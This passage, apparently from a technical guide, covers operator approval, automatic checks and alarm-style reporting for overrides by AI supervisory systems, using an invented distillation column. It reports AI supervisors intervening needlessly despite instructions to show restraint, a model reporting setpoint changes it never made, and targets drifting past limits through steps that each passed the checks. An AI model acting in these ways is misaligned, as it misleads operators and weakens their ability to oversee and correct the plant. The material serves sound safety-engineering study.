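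Conditions in a plant change even if nobody touches anything. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this effect in five simulated computer systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. They rechecked acceptable actions against the system's state eight simulation steps later, and between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable, depending on the system. The approvers were automatic and the steps have no common length in seconds, so these rates can't be applied to a plant. But a plant's process also keeps changing while a person decides, and people usually take longer than software.

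### Fixing the action and issuing the approval

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for electricity-grid control rooms, in which a language model answers operators' questions by running analyses on a computer model of the Greek transmission network. An operator must approve the use of three of its nine tools, one that simulates the loss of a power line and two that start forecasts. None of them switches real equipment, so an override in a plant needs additional steps.

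The software first has to record exactly what the operator is approving. When the language model proposes one of the three actions, a separate software layer stores the user, the session, the tool and its exact settings, and shows the operator an approval prompt. The operator must confirm in that prompt, not in the chat. This ties the approval to the stored proposal, which may differ from what the operator wanted. In 3 of 60 test runs, the task called for two line outages, but the model proposed only one, and the layer stored that proposal.

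For the column, the stored request might be "raise the pressure limit from 1.12 to 1.25 bar for 20 minutes", together with the current readings and the time the control system took them. The software should get those readings directly from the control system. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested a safeguard that compared the current version of a database record with the version an AI model believed it had read. The safeguard let through unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions, because some models wrote down the wrong version number. When the software recorded the version itself, no unsafe changes got through.

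The software then issues an approval that works once and expires. In the design by Mylonas and colleagues, this is a digital token that lasts 300 seconds by default. The software claims it in a single indivisible operation, so two simultaneous attempts cannot both use it. In their tests, the layer rejected every used or expired token. The same language model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it when the layer was absent, and never did so when the layer was present. The test program approved the proposals in place of an operator, so these results concern only whether the software enforces approval.

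The expiry time has to suit the process. With the column's pressure rising by 0.02 bar a minute, an approval lasting 300 seconds would allow it to rise from 1.04 to 1.14 bar, past the programmed limit. Shraga and colleagues give each approval its own lifetime by dividing the remaining margin by the recent rate of change, much as Alhazmi calculates time to limit. They also set a maximum, so that a briefly steady reading cannot produce an approval that lasts for hours. The lifetime starts when the system takes the readings, because conditions can change while the operator is deciding. In the simulations, this rule cut the share of approvals that went stale to between 0% and 1.8%. However, because the rule averages recent changes, a sudden acceleration can bring the process to its limit before the approval expires.

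### Checking again, acting and closing

Mylonas and colleagues describe no second check of the grid's state before an approved action runs. That matters little for a simulation, where a late result is only out of date. A plant needs this check, and its engineers must choose what to check. Zheng and colleagues compared the options on 16 computing operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. A rule that blocked the action after any change also blocked it in all the harmless cases, and a check of the record's version blocked it in 80% of them. A check of named safety conditions blocked none of the harmless cases and caught every unsafe change those conditions covered, but it missed all five extra hazards outside them.

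A plant has to use named conditions because its readings never stop changing. The check also needs to happen as close to the action as possible. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between the two, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe whether or not the software checked first. Software cannot hold a pressure still the way it can lock a database record, so the conditions should leave some margin for movement during the last second or two.

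The process industry already has a model for this check. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes NE 178, a recommendation for passing requests from outside software into a plant's core controls. It was issued by NAMUR, an association of companies that use process automation. One step checks whether the plant's current state allows the request. If a request involves several changes and one is impossible, the system rejects them all, so the column would not get a feed cut without the matching steam cut. Pakala and Diedrich's *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* demonstrates the steps on a water tank, where the system closes the inlet valve on request only if the water level is above the midpoint between its upper and lower thresholds.

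If the conditions hold, the component with write access makes the change. The connection may fail just after the component sends the command, before it receives confirmation that the command arrived. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach a unique key to each approved action so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Old controllers may not support such keys, but it can help to state the final value in the command. "Set the limit to 1.25 bar" is harmless if sent twice, but repeating "raise the limit by 0.13 bar" would put the limit above the trip point.

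The software then has to check that the command took effect. Electrical substations have a standard method, select-before-operate, that covers several of these steps. According to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, the operator's software first selects a switch, and in the stricter version also sends the intended position. The device reserves the switch for that user and releases it if no command arrives in time. In the stricter version, the device then reports whether the operation succeeded, according to Schneider Electric's *Control Models*; the basic version sends no such report. To confirm a change to the column's pressure limit, the software only needs to read the new value back from the controller. After a feed cut, it should read the flow meter, because a controller can accept a new setpoint while the valve stays stuck.

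Finally, the software closes the approval once the system has used it, the operator has withdrawn it or it has expired. Permits for hazardous maintenance work follow the same principle. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2021) gives 12 hours or the end of the shift as an example of how long a high-risk permit may last. Nobody may work under a suspended permit until someone revalidates it, and a cancelled permit cannot be used again. According to *Why are permit to work systems important?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, a permit system should also include a process for handing the plant back when the work is done. On the column, someone therefore has to decide in advance how the higher limit will end, because the software cannot simply restore the old limit after 20 minutes if the pressure is still above it.

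### When the pressure rises while the operator decides

Suppose the supervisory system has already cut the column's feed to 60%, the lowest permitted rate, which slows the pressure rise to 0.005 bar a minute. At 1.04 bar, the system requests approval to raise the pressure limit to 1.25 bar. The engineers allow this override only if the pressure is below 1.08 bar, the reflux drum is at least a third full, and the trip is active. At the current rate, the pressure will reach 1.08 bar eight minutes after the readings, so the approval will expire then.

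After three minutes, the pressure is 1.055 bar. The cooling pump then weakens further, and the pressure starts to rise by 0.015 bar a minute. The operator is still studying the original readings and approves the action at minute six. The approval covers the right action, is unused and is valid for another two minutes. But the pressure is now 1.10 bar, so the check at execution fails and the system does not change the limit.

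The system must tell the operator this immediately, or they will assume that the limit is now 1.25 bar. At the present rate, the column will go to standby in 80 seconds, which is too little time for a second review, so the programmed rule takes effect. Shraga and colleagues warn that holding an action back is not inherently safe, but here the engineers have chosen standby as the fallback. The system has not breached its obligation to complete approved work, because the approval's conditions no longer hold. If the pressure had reached only 1.07 bar at minute six and the other two conditions still held, the system would have raised the limit, even though the readings had changed since the request.

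A live countdown would have warned the operator earlier. At minute four, the pressure was 1.07 bar and would pass 1.08 in 40 seconds. The averaging rule used by Shraga and colleagues, applied once a minute, would have shown 100 seconds left, because it gives the latest change a weight of only 10%. For a process that can accelerate this quickly, the countdown should use the fastest recent rise.

The failed check should also cancel the approval, even though it has two minutes left. Otherwise, if the system sends a new request with fresh readings and looser conditions and the operator refuses it, badly designed software could apply the old approval to the new request. Santos-Grueiro shows that separate checks for an unexpired approval and for current facts can both pass in such a case, although nobody approved the action under those facts. The software should therefore give each request its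 own number and accept an approval only with the readings and conditions that carry the same number.

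## Automatic checks before an override takes effect

The software described so far confirms that an action is the one the operator approved and that its conditions still hold. Software can also check whether the action itself is acceptable, either before an operator sees it or in place of an operator when nobody has time to look. Engineers first have to write a second set of limits for overrides, because software that enforced only the normal rules would refuse every override. On the invented distillation column, the engineers might let the supervisory system propose pressure limits of up to 1.25 bar and have the software refuse anything higher.

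### From a list of permitted actions to a simulation

The simplest checks need no prediction. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) used them on a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In each run, an AI model could change one setpoint. Separate software compared every command with a list of permitted setpoints, a permitted range, a maximum step, a minimum wait between changes, and limits on the total change per hour and overall. It also refused commands if a person had recently changed something.

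In 14 runs, the software refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen tried to change a setpoint that was not allowed in that run, nine would have exceeded the overall limit, and one was too large a step. The refusal rate is high partly because Joo and Kim did not tell the model which setpoint it could change or what the limits were, so it had to learn them from the refusals. The model still brought the air to the target condition in 12 of the 14 runs.

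These checks don't test whether there is a good reason for the action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial plants, requires the AI model to fill in an action record. The record contains the proposed action, the suspected fault, the evidence, the model's authority and confidence, and a way to reverse the action or recover from it. Software then applies five tests.

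| Test | What the software checks | A proposal on the column that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The record has every required field and refers to real equipment | Opening a valve that does not exist |
| Evidence | The cited readings exist, are current and agree with the plant's state | A higher pressure limit based on an hour-old reading |
| Hazard | The record identifies the danger that matters for this action | A higher pressure limit with no mention of the draining reflux drum |
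| Permission | The action is within the system's authority and follows the procedure | A feed cut to 35% when the signed document stops at 40% |
| Consequences | A simulation or rule predicts no unacceptable effect within a set period | A higher pressure limit that leads to a trip within 30 minutes |

A proposal must pass every test to be eligible. In the version that Vyas and Mercangöz built into their simulated acetone plant, a sensor reading counts as evidence but the AI model's own diagnosis does not. Misra and colleagues also accept "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper responses. In one of their distillation cases, the system lacks the authority to act, so it must pass the decision to someone else.

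Of the automatic checks, predicting the consequences of an override takes the most work. Alhazmi's software copies the current state of the simulated chemical plant and runs it forward six hours, once with the proposed move and once without. It refuses a move that would cause a trip or bring one forward by more than six minutes. It also refuses a move that would leave the reactor too close to its pressure or temperature limit, if doing nothing would leave more room. The comparison with doing nothing is useful in a serious upset, when every option may end in a trip.

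*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed rules with simulation. Fixed rules take almost no computing time, so the AI model can revise a refused proposal many times. But the rules can pass a temperature setpoint that the plant can't reach because its cooling is already at full capacity. A simulation would catch this, but it is slow and leaves time for only a few attempts. A refusal should therefore state which limit the proposal would break and by how much. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), control passes to the safety system if the software finds no safe plan in time. The column could go to standby first, with the trip as a fallback.

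### Permitted actions that make things worse

An action that passes the checks is permitted, but it may not be the best one for the plant. Misra and colleagues warn that passing all their tests does not show that the model or the plant is safe, because the people who wrote the rules may have left something out. When Vyas and Mercangöz submitted 20 deliberately unacceptable proposals, automatic tests blocked only 12. Of the 12 blocked, four tried to bypass a protection, six requested emergency measures without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure.

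In the leaking drum case described earlier, a language model took a permitted but harmful action when it lowered the level setpoint and hastened the trip. In another run, a valve that vents hydrogen gradually lost capacity. With no check on the consequences of its actions, an agent repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint, always within the permitted ranges. The plant kept running through the fault but stopped at about 237 minutes, after the valve had recovered, because the reflux drum had run low. When a simulation checked the agent's proposals, the plant did not stop.

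Checks can also reject good actions. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), an AI model set purity targets for a simulated column every five minutes, and software simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead to check it against nine limits. Of the 590 rejections, 534 occurred because the product specification, 99% purity, was also one of the limits. Ordinary control sometimes settled slightly above 99%, so the software rejected even the correct target. Under one set of feed conditions, this happened at the first step of all 50 runs, and the runs ended there because the software had no earlier target to fall back on. Engineers therefore need to leave a margin between a normal target and the limit that a check enforces.

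### Five ways of checking, tested on 20 faults

Vyas and Mercangöz compared several checks under the same conditions. They tested OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model and three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the 20 scenarios involved one to three faults, such as failed pumps, lost cooling or a biased sensor. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table shows how many scenarios ended in a stop. The "fixed tests" are the first four from *ADMITBench*, which need no simulation.

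| Check on the agent's proposals | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by a second call to the same model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed tests | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed tests and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

For the three stronger models, nearly all of the improvement came from having an agent rather than from the checks. The unchecked versions stopped the plant only seven times, and the checked versions stopped it five to eight times. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each case once, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance.

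The fixed tests made a large difference only for Llama, the weakest model, and probably not by blocking bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without checks but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes with the fixed tests. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the action record and receiving specific refusals may have helped the model find a usable command. Their experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the tests themselves. Vyas and Mercangöz also helped to write *ADMITBench*, so an independent trial would be useful.

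Llama's failures without the fixed tests show that no check on proposals can catch a proposal that was never made. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the main AI model left the product 13.6 percentage points off its target composition in all three runs. The model acted only after Alhazmi added the size of the deviation to the summary it received.

Using a second call to the same model to review overrides did little for the stronger models and may have made Llama worse. The second call receives the same description of the plant and may repeat the same mistake. In an earlier set of runs, where GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted, the plant stopped 11 times with this review, nine times with no check, five times with the simulation, and five times with the fixed tests. Checks may matter more for a supervisor that acts often, although Vyas and Mercangöz also changed the diagnosis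 method and the feedback between the two sets of runs.

If no proposal would fully restore normal operation, the simulation check in these runs chose the one with the best predicted outcome, provided that it was better than doing nothing. In the earlier set, only 3% of decisions accepted the first proposal as a full recovery, so this fallback was important. Overrides need a similar fallback because they arise when every option has drawbacks.

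Checking also takes time. With GPT-5 nano, the average decision took 8 seconds with no check, 28 with the fixed tests and 118 with the simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during each decision. The invented column has four minutes until standby, so a 118-second decision would use almost half of that time before an operator saw the request.

### Supervisors that act when nothing is needed

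Alhazmi tested more capable models on the Tennessee Eastman process. Each type of supervisor ran 13 scenarios three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs of up to 48 simulated hours each. In five scenarios, the basic loops could cope alone, so the right decision was to leave the plant as it was. In five others, the plant always tripped under the basic loops alone. The last three required a change of product grade.

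| Supervisor | Runs without a trip, of 39 | Needless interventions, of 15 runs | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic loops only | 24 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Script with nine alarm rules | 39 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 1,001 |
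| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 1,058 |

The AI supervisors avoided almost every trip, but full conventional control, which included Ricker's constraint-override loops, avoided them all, never intervened needlessly and produced more. The AI supervisors began each run with those loops switched off but could switch them on, so some of their success was due to the loops. In a wider set of 64 disturbances, switching on the loops alone kept the plant running every time. The AI models were much better than the script at explaining what had gone wrong. The main model's final diagnosis was correct 26 times, compared with three for the script, which supports using such models to advise operators.

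The needless interventions mentioned earlier, in 40 of 60 runs, are harder to justify because the models had been told to show restraint and had, at each decision, an exact forecast of the next six hours if nobody acted. More reasoning did not reduce these interventions, since Claude Sonnet-5 intervened slightly more often at high effort than at low. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents asked to fix bugs that did not exist. Going from low to extra-high reasoning effort raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone from 61.5% to 65.8%, which could be chance, and changing the instructions helped more.

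Alhazmi's checks refused only moves that would make matters worse, so they did not prevent needless interventions either. When Alhazmi removed them, the main model still completed all 39 runs. While the checks were in place, the simulation had vetoed none of the model's 468 decisions, and the fixed limits had refused only three proposals, for slightly oversized steps. This is weak evidence that a plant could do without checks. The main model could run the same simulation before proposing anything, so it had probably discarded its worst options. The other configurations had between 10 and 27 proposals refused, and Alhazmi did not test them without the checks. Also, 39 runs without a trip are compatible with a true trip rate of up to about 9%.

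Alhazmi concludes that software has to enforce restraint by blocking any move while the forecast without it stays within safety limits and production targets. In a small pilot with one model and four scenarios, a strict gate of this kind cut the share of time that the plant ran without handing control to an operator from 100% to about 41%. That is a large drop for a supervisor that is supposed to manage the whole plant. The drop would probably be smaller if the gate applied only to overrides, because the supervisor could still make ordinary adjustments. On the column, the gate would block a higher pressure limit if the forecast showed the pressure levelling off at 1.10 bar, but not if it showed the pressure reaching 1.12 bar in four minutes.

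### Harm from steps that each pass

Three of Alhazmi's 156 AI-supervised runs ended in a trip, and every move that reached the plant in those runs had passed the checks. (Alhazmi writes that the checks rejected nothing in the three runs, but also reports that the simulation vetoed two proposals in one of them.) *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives a general definition of this problem for AI agents that use software tools. If a₁, a₂, …, a_T are the agent's actions, then

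safe(a_t, given its immediate context) = true for every t,

and yet the whole sequence breaks a safety rule. For example, an agent may read an internal document and then send an email. Both actions are harmless separately, but if the document contained passwords, the sequence may leak them.

A plant's current state reflects much of its history, so a simulation that starts from the current levels and pressures will show the effects of earlier changes if it runs long enough. In the run where five changes drained a vessel, the six-hour simulation of the last change ended just under an hour before the trip, so one more hour would probably have revealed it. All three trips came from the level in the same vessel. The checks required a safety margin for the reactor's pressure and temperature, but for vessel levels they tested only whether a trip would occur within the six hours.

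A longer simulation does not help when the danger comes from moves the supervisor has not yet proposed. In 6 of Rosenthal's 10 runs at one operating point, after a 20% increase in feed, the AI model began to propose the column's current purity as the target instead of the product specification, so the target drifted with the column. Each early proposal kept the column within all nine limits for the next 30 minutes. In one case without the checks, the share of lighter liquid in the bottom product reached 69%, when it should have been 1%.

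With the checks, the drift stopped just inside the limit, but the column did not recover. The software fell back on the last target it had accepted, which had itself drifted. It then rejected the AI model's attempt to return to the specification, because the simulation showed the column could not make such a large jump. One extra line in the model's instructions prevented the drift in all ten repeat runs. Rosenthal concludes that the supervisor has to keep to the specification itself, while the checks limit the damage if it doesn't.

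Joo and Kim's limit on total change is a simple defence against this kind of drift. They allowed one temperature setpoint to range over 6 °C but to change by only 3 °C in total, regardless of the number of steps. The column's engineers could similarly cap the total increase in the pressure limit at 0.13 bar. But a cap on one setpoint would not have prevented the trip that followed five changes, because those changes involved different parts of the plant.

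A stronger check tests whether the plant could still return to a safe state after the override. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes filters that accept a command only if a safe backup path remains afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews methods that simulate a proposed move followed by a fixed backup procedure. These methods suit a plant because its engineers have usually written such a procedure already.

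On the column, the backup procedure would be the move to standby. Before each step, the software would simulate that step followed by the move to standby, and accept the step only if the column reached standby without crossing a limit. If the software then rejects the next step, it can still put the column on standby, because the last accepted step passed this check. A long series of accepted steps therefore cannot leave the column unable to reach standby. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), this guarantee requires that the plant can remain in the final safe state indefinitely, so standby does not qualify if it slowly drains the reflux drum. The check does not test whether a step is wise, and a supervisor could still waste a day's production on steps that pass.

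### Checks that start from a perfect copy of the plant

The simulations in both studies used information that no real plant can provide. Alhazmi's simulations started from the exact values of all 50 variables that describe the plant's state and included which disturbance was active. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated proposals on an identical copy of their plant. When Alhazmi withheld the information about the disturbance in the small pilot, without the strict gate, the share of time the plant ran without an operator fell from 100% to 84.5%.

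Small errors matter more near a limit, which is where overrides happen. Suppose the pressure in the column is 1.04 bar and rising by 0.02 bar a minute, but the simulation uses a rate of 0.015. It predicts 1.19 bar after ten minutes, comfortably below a raised limit of 1.25 bar, but the real pressure would be 1.24 bar. If the AI model uses the same simulation to plan its moves, it will make the same error, and the check won't catch it.

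Vyas and colleagues therefore recommend that software keep comparing the plant with the prediction after a slow action starts. On the column, the gap would be 0.01 bar after two minutes, and the software could stop the override if the gap exceeded what sensor noise can explain. The comparison has to use readings from the plant rather than the AI model's reports, because in at least 4 of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, the model reported setpoint changes that it had not made.

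Another limitation is that the 20-fault study tested small models, well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models would probably diagnose faults better, but the reasoning-effort results give little reason to assume they would leave a healthy plant alone. Neither study compared AI supervisors with human operators. Both kept the AI within its permitted setpoints, so they tested ordinary supervisory moves rather than overrides, which start with less room for error.

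### Approving a plan instead of a step

An operator who sees one proposed step at a time has the same blind spot as the software, and usually has no six-hour simulation to help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that approving individual actions is already under strain in software, and lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative. The Claude Code users mentioned earlier were also much more likely to reject a plan than a single command.

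A list of steps is not enough, though, because it does not show which steps rest on guesses, as *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on AI programming tools, points out. *Waypoint* cites a system in which engineers approved 82% of the plans, and notes that approval alone does not show how carefully anyone read them. Some developers also assumed that the agent had followed the approved plan, so they put less effort into checking its work.

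For the column, a plan might cut the feed to 60% immediately, raise the pressure limit to 1.25 bar for 20 minutes if the pressure is still rising after five minutes, and go to standby if the reflux drum falls below a third full. The request should show the predicted pressure and drum level throughout, and include the assumption that the failing pump will not get worse. The operator can then judge that assumption, perhaps by calling the pump crew. Software would still check each step when it came due.

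The approval should end if the readings depart from the prediction or if the AI model changes its diagnosis. In another of Alhazmi's three trips, the model correctly identified a change in feed composition and switched on the right control loops. About half an hour later, it wrongly diagnosed the loss of a feed, and the changes it made in response led to the trip. An operator's approval of a plan for the first fault would not have covered those changes, so the software should have required a new request.

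Software should apply these conditions, because AI models are bad at judging when to ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested models on requests that sometimes needed clarification or repair. The model Astra made 303 of its 321 wrong or unreadable decisions on tasks where it should have gone ahead, and Claude made 468 of its 551 errors on such tasks. Unnecessary questions like these would add to approval fatigue in a control room.

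The request should also list what the automatic checks covered. A label such as "passed all checks" could make operators less careful, much as standing rules seemed to do for Yan's participants. A more specific label, such as "No trip predicted within 30 minutes; later drum level not checked", shows operators what they still need to check.

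## How and when to tell operators about an override already made

Some overrides go ahead without case-by-case approval, usually under a standing permission. Operators then rely on a later report, and its form matters as much as its timing. If the report is easy to miss, operators may give commands to a plant that no longer behaves as they expect, but if every report demands attention, they may miss an important one.

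### Alarm, notice, display, summary or log

The American alarm standard ISA-18.2, quoted in VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, defines an alarm as an indication of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. By these criteria, the message "Feed cut to 40%" is not an alarm unless operators have a defined response to it.

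Messages that are not alarms need other forms. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known in industry as EEMUA 191, treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. Five forms are enough for overrides.

| Form | What the operator has to do | Example on the invented distillation column |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Respond within a limited time | "Cooling failing, pressure rising: call the pump crew" |
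| Notice | Read it soon | "Feed cut to 40% at 02:00" |
| Status display | Check it before giving a command | A line that stays on screen while the feed is below its usual minimum |
| Shift summary | Read it at handover | "Three feed cuts overnight" |
| Log entry | Nothing | The exact time and size of each change |

A log entry alone does not count as a later report, because operators may never open the log. Every override therefore needs at least a line in a summary that a named person reads.

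### The alarm standards and their benchmark rates

EEMUA's guide was first published in 1999. The American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009 and was revised in 2016. IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is an international adaptation of ISA-18.2. Both standards cover the whole life of an alarm system, from deciding which alarms to have to auditing how well they work. IEC 62682 covers every alarm that the control system presents to operators but excludes other event data, so a plant has to write its own rules for reporting overrides that are not alarms.

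The standards and the guide give benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects them for large plants with a central control room. The last column of the table shows how override reports could cause a plant to exceed each benchmark.

| Measure | Target | Poor | Override reports that would make it worse |
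|---|---|---|---|
| Average new alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 | An alarm for every routine override |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 | An alarm for each step of an override during an upset |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% | The same |
| Stale alarms, active for about 24 hours or more | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 | An alarm that stays on throughout a long override |
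| Priority of alarms | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure | High priority for every override |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm in ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, act and see the process respond. VanCamp, a member of the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term. But according to VanCamp, these figures come largely from the experience of the companies on the committees, and the figures need more research on human performance. They are therefore better treated as rough guides than as measured limits.

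Many control rooms have little capacity for extra alarms. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles met EEMUA's target for normal operation, and that keeping to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset was harder. These figures are two decades old, but VanCamp still describes poorly performing systems with peaks of more than 250 alarms in ten minutes.

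Suppose a supervisory system makes a decision every five minutes, as Google's cooling controller does, and each decision overrides a rule. If every override raises an alarm, the operator gets 12 an hour, which uses up the whole allowance even when nothing is wrong with the plant. There is even less room for override alarms during an upset. The simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz has 22 process alarms. If eight of them sound within ten minutes and the supervisory system adds one each for a feed cut, a steam cut and a higher pressure limit, the total of 11 counts as a flood. The higher limit leaves the operator less time before a trip, but its alarm is just one of the 11.

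VanCamp lists "for your information" messages among the common causes of excessive alarm rates. When the rate is too high, operators miss some alarms and take the rest less seriously. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, also warns that alarm floods, false alarms and unclear messages can leave operators worse off.

### Five questions for each override

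Engineers can settle most of these questions when they grant a standing permission, and the software can resolve the rest during operation. One override may need several kinds of report.

1. Does the operator need to act within a limited time? If so, raise an alarm that states the action. If an alarm for the same problem is already active, add the override to its text.
2. Will the override change how the plant responds to the operator's next command? If so, send a notice immediately and mark the affected controls on the screen.
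3. Is the override still in force? If so, keep it on a status display.
4. Is it repeating? If so, combine the past occurrences into one line with a count, and tell the engineer responsible for the permission.
5. Does the next shift need to know? If so, put it in the shift summary. If not, put it in a weekly report to that engineer.

Answering the first question can show that reporting an override afterwards is the wrong arrangement. If the supervisory system raises the column's pressure limit and then reports it, the operator has four minutes to reverse the change without shutting off the feed, but needs five to check the column and decide. An alarm, however loud, would therefore fail HSE's requirement for enough time. The engineers should require approval before this override or ban it.

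The second question identifies overrides that need no response but can make an ordinary command harmful. In the plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, the reflux drum normally returns 80 kilomoles of liquid an hour to the column and releases about 73 as product, so about 153 must condense to keep the drum level steady. If the feed and steam fall to 40% and the vapour falls in proportion, only about 61 condense. An operator who does not know this and manually sets the return flow to its usual 80 will drain the drum, even if no product leaves it. A notice of the override should therefore appear beside the return-flow control as well as in a list of messages.

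An override can also switch on and off repeatedly when a reading hovers around the value that triggers it. Alarm engineers call an alarm that does this "chattering", commonly defined as sounding three or more times in a minute. They usually fix it with a delay or a deadband, which is a gap between the value that starts the alarm and the value that ends it. Both also work for overrides. For example, if the column's supervisory system may cut the feed when the pressure is above 1.03 bar, it could wait until the pressure falls below 1.01 bar before restoring the feed. This reduces the number of reports and disturbs the plant less.

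The person who needs the override report may not be in the control room. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a physics experiment that sends critical alarms immediately at any hour and holds non-critical ones until business hours. One coordinator carries a phone that receives the alarms, and critical ones also go to a dispatch office with a prioritised list of experts to call. A plant could send override reports to its engineers in the same way, and wake one only if the permission to override is in doubt.

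### When overrides repeat or persist

A single feed cut may need only a notice, but a third in one night suggests that something is wrong with the pump, the rule or the supervisory system. Reports should then lead to a change in what the system may do. Dai and colleagues' proposed escalation sequence, described earlier, narrows the system's authority after a breach and eventually requires human authorisation. They also count repeated corrections as a warning, so if software keeps having to repair the system's proposals to make them feasible, that alone can narrow the permitted actions or prompt a human review. Each warning signal needs a response fixed in advance and a named person responsible for escalation.

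For the column, the engineers might write the following rules:

- The first feed cut in any eight hours may last 30 minutes, as the signed document allows.
- The second may last 15 minutes.
- Any further cut needs the operator's approval until the process engineer has found the cause.
- If a cut reaches its time limit and the pressure is still rising, the column goes to standby.

These rules shorten the override without reducing its size, because a feed cut moves the column towards a safe state and a smaller cut might not stop the pressure rising. If an override moves the plant away from a safe state, for example by raising a pressure limit, the engineers should reduce its size as well.

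The count has to cover the whole eight hours, even if the shift changes, and the software should also add up the minutes the cuts last. Otherwise, the system could make three 20-minute cuts and keep the feed below its minimum for an hour, even though no single cut exceeds the limit.

The drawback of escalation is that requests for approval start to arrive when the plant is already in trouble and the operator is busy. A holding action can give the operator more time, and the system should finish any override in progress under the terms that applied when it began. The operator also needs a notice whenever the system's authority narrows, because the plant will respond differently to the next fault. An operator who has watched the system cut the feed twice may expect it to do so again, even though it is now waiting for approval.

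An override may recur because the rule is too tight, as some of the constraints on Luo and colleagues' cooling controller were, rather than because the system is at fault. The engineer who receives the repeated reports should therefore consider changing the rule, as well as repairing the equipment or withdrawing the permission to override.

### The column after a minute, an hour and a shift

Suppose the cooling pump falters at night, and at 02:00 the supervisory system cuts the feed to 40% under its standing permission. At 02:01, the operator has a single cooling alarm, with an instruction to call the pump crew. The feed cut needs no separate response, so it appears in the text of that alarm. The cut also changes how the drum will respond to commands, so a notice appears beside the return-flow control. The status display shows "Feed 40%, usual minimum 60%, since 02:00, ends by 02:30".

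The pump recovers by itself, and the system restores the feed at 02:14. The pump falters again, and the system cuts the feed a second time, from 02:27 to 02:39. When the pump falters a third time, at 02:48, the system has to request approval for a full cut. It reduces the feed to the permitted 60% while it waits, and makes the full cut when the operator approves it at 02:53.

At 03:00, an hour after the first feed cut, the operator has had three alarms, one for each pump failure. Alarms for the start and end of every cut would have brought the total to eight. The status display shows the current cut on one line, noting that it is the third and that the operator approved it. The process engineer has received a message that the standing permission is suspended. Whether to send such a message at night depends on whether the operator can manage without the engineer until morning.

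The crew switches to the spare pump at 03:05, and the feed returns to normal at 03:10. The summary at the 06:00 handover should say that three feed cuts lasted 43 minutes in total and reduced the feed by the equivalent of about 26 minutes at the full rate, that the product made during the cuts needs testing, and that any further cut will need approval. It should also say that the column is running on its spare pump with no other in reserve, which matters most to the next shift because another pump failure would be harder to manage. The summary does not need to list every change. The IEC standard includes shift-change procedures and a review of alarms, and the override summary could be part of that review.

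### The formaldehyde-plant experiments

The closest experimental evidence is about how people handle alarms, not how they respond to override reports. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 volunteers run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The researchers split the volunteers into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87 of them.

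The first group had an ordinary alarm system. The second had alarm rationalisation, which ranked the alarms and filtered out non-critical ones. The third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had all this and an AI system that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and gave a shortened list of steps. The volunteers still made every change themselves.

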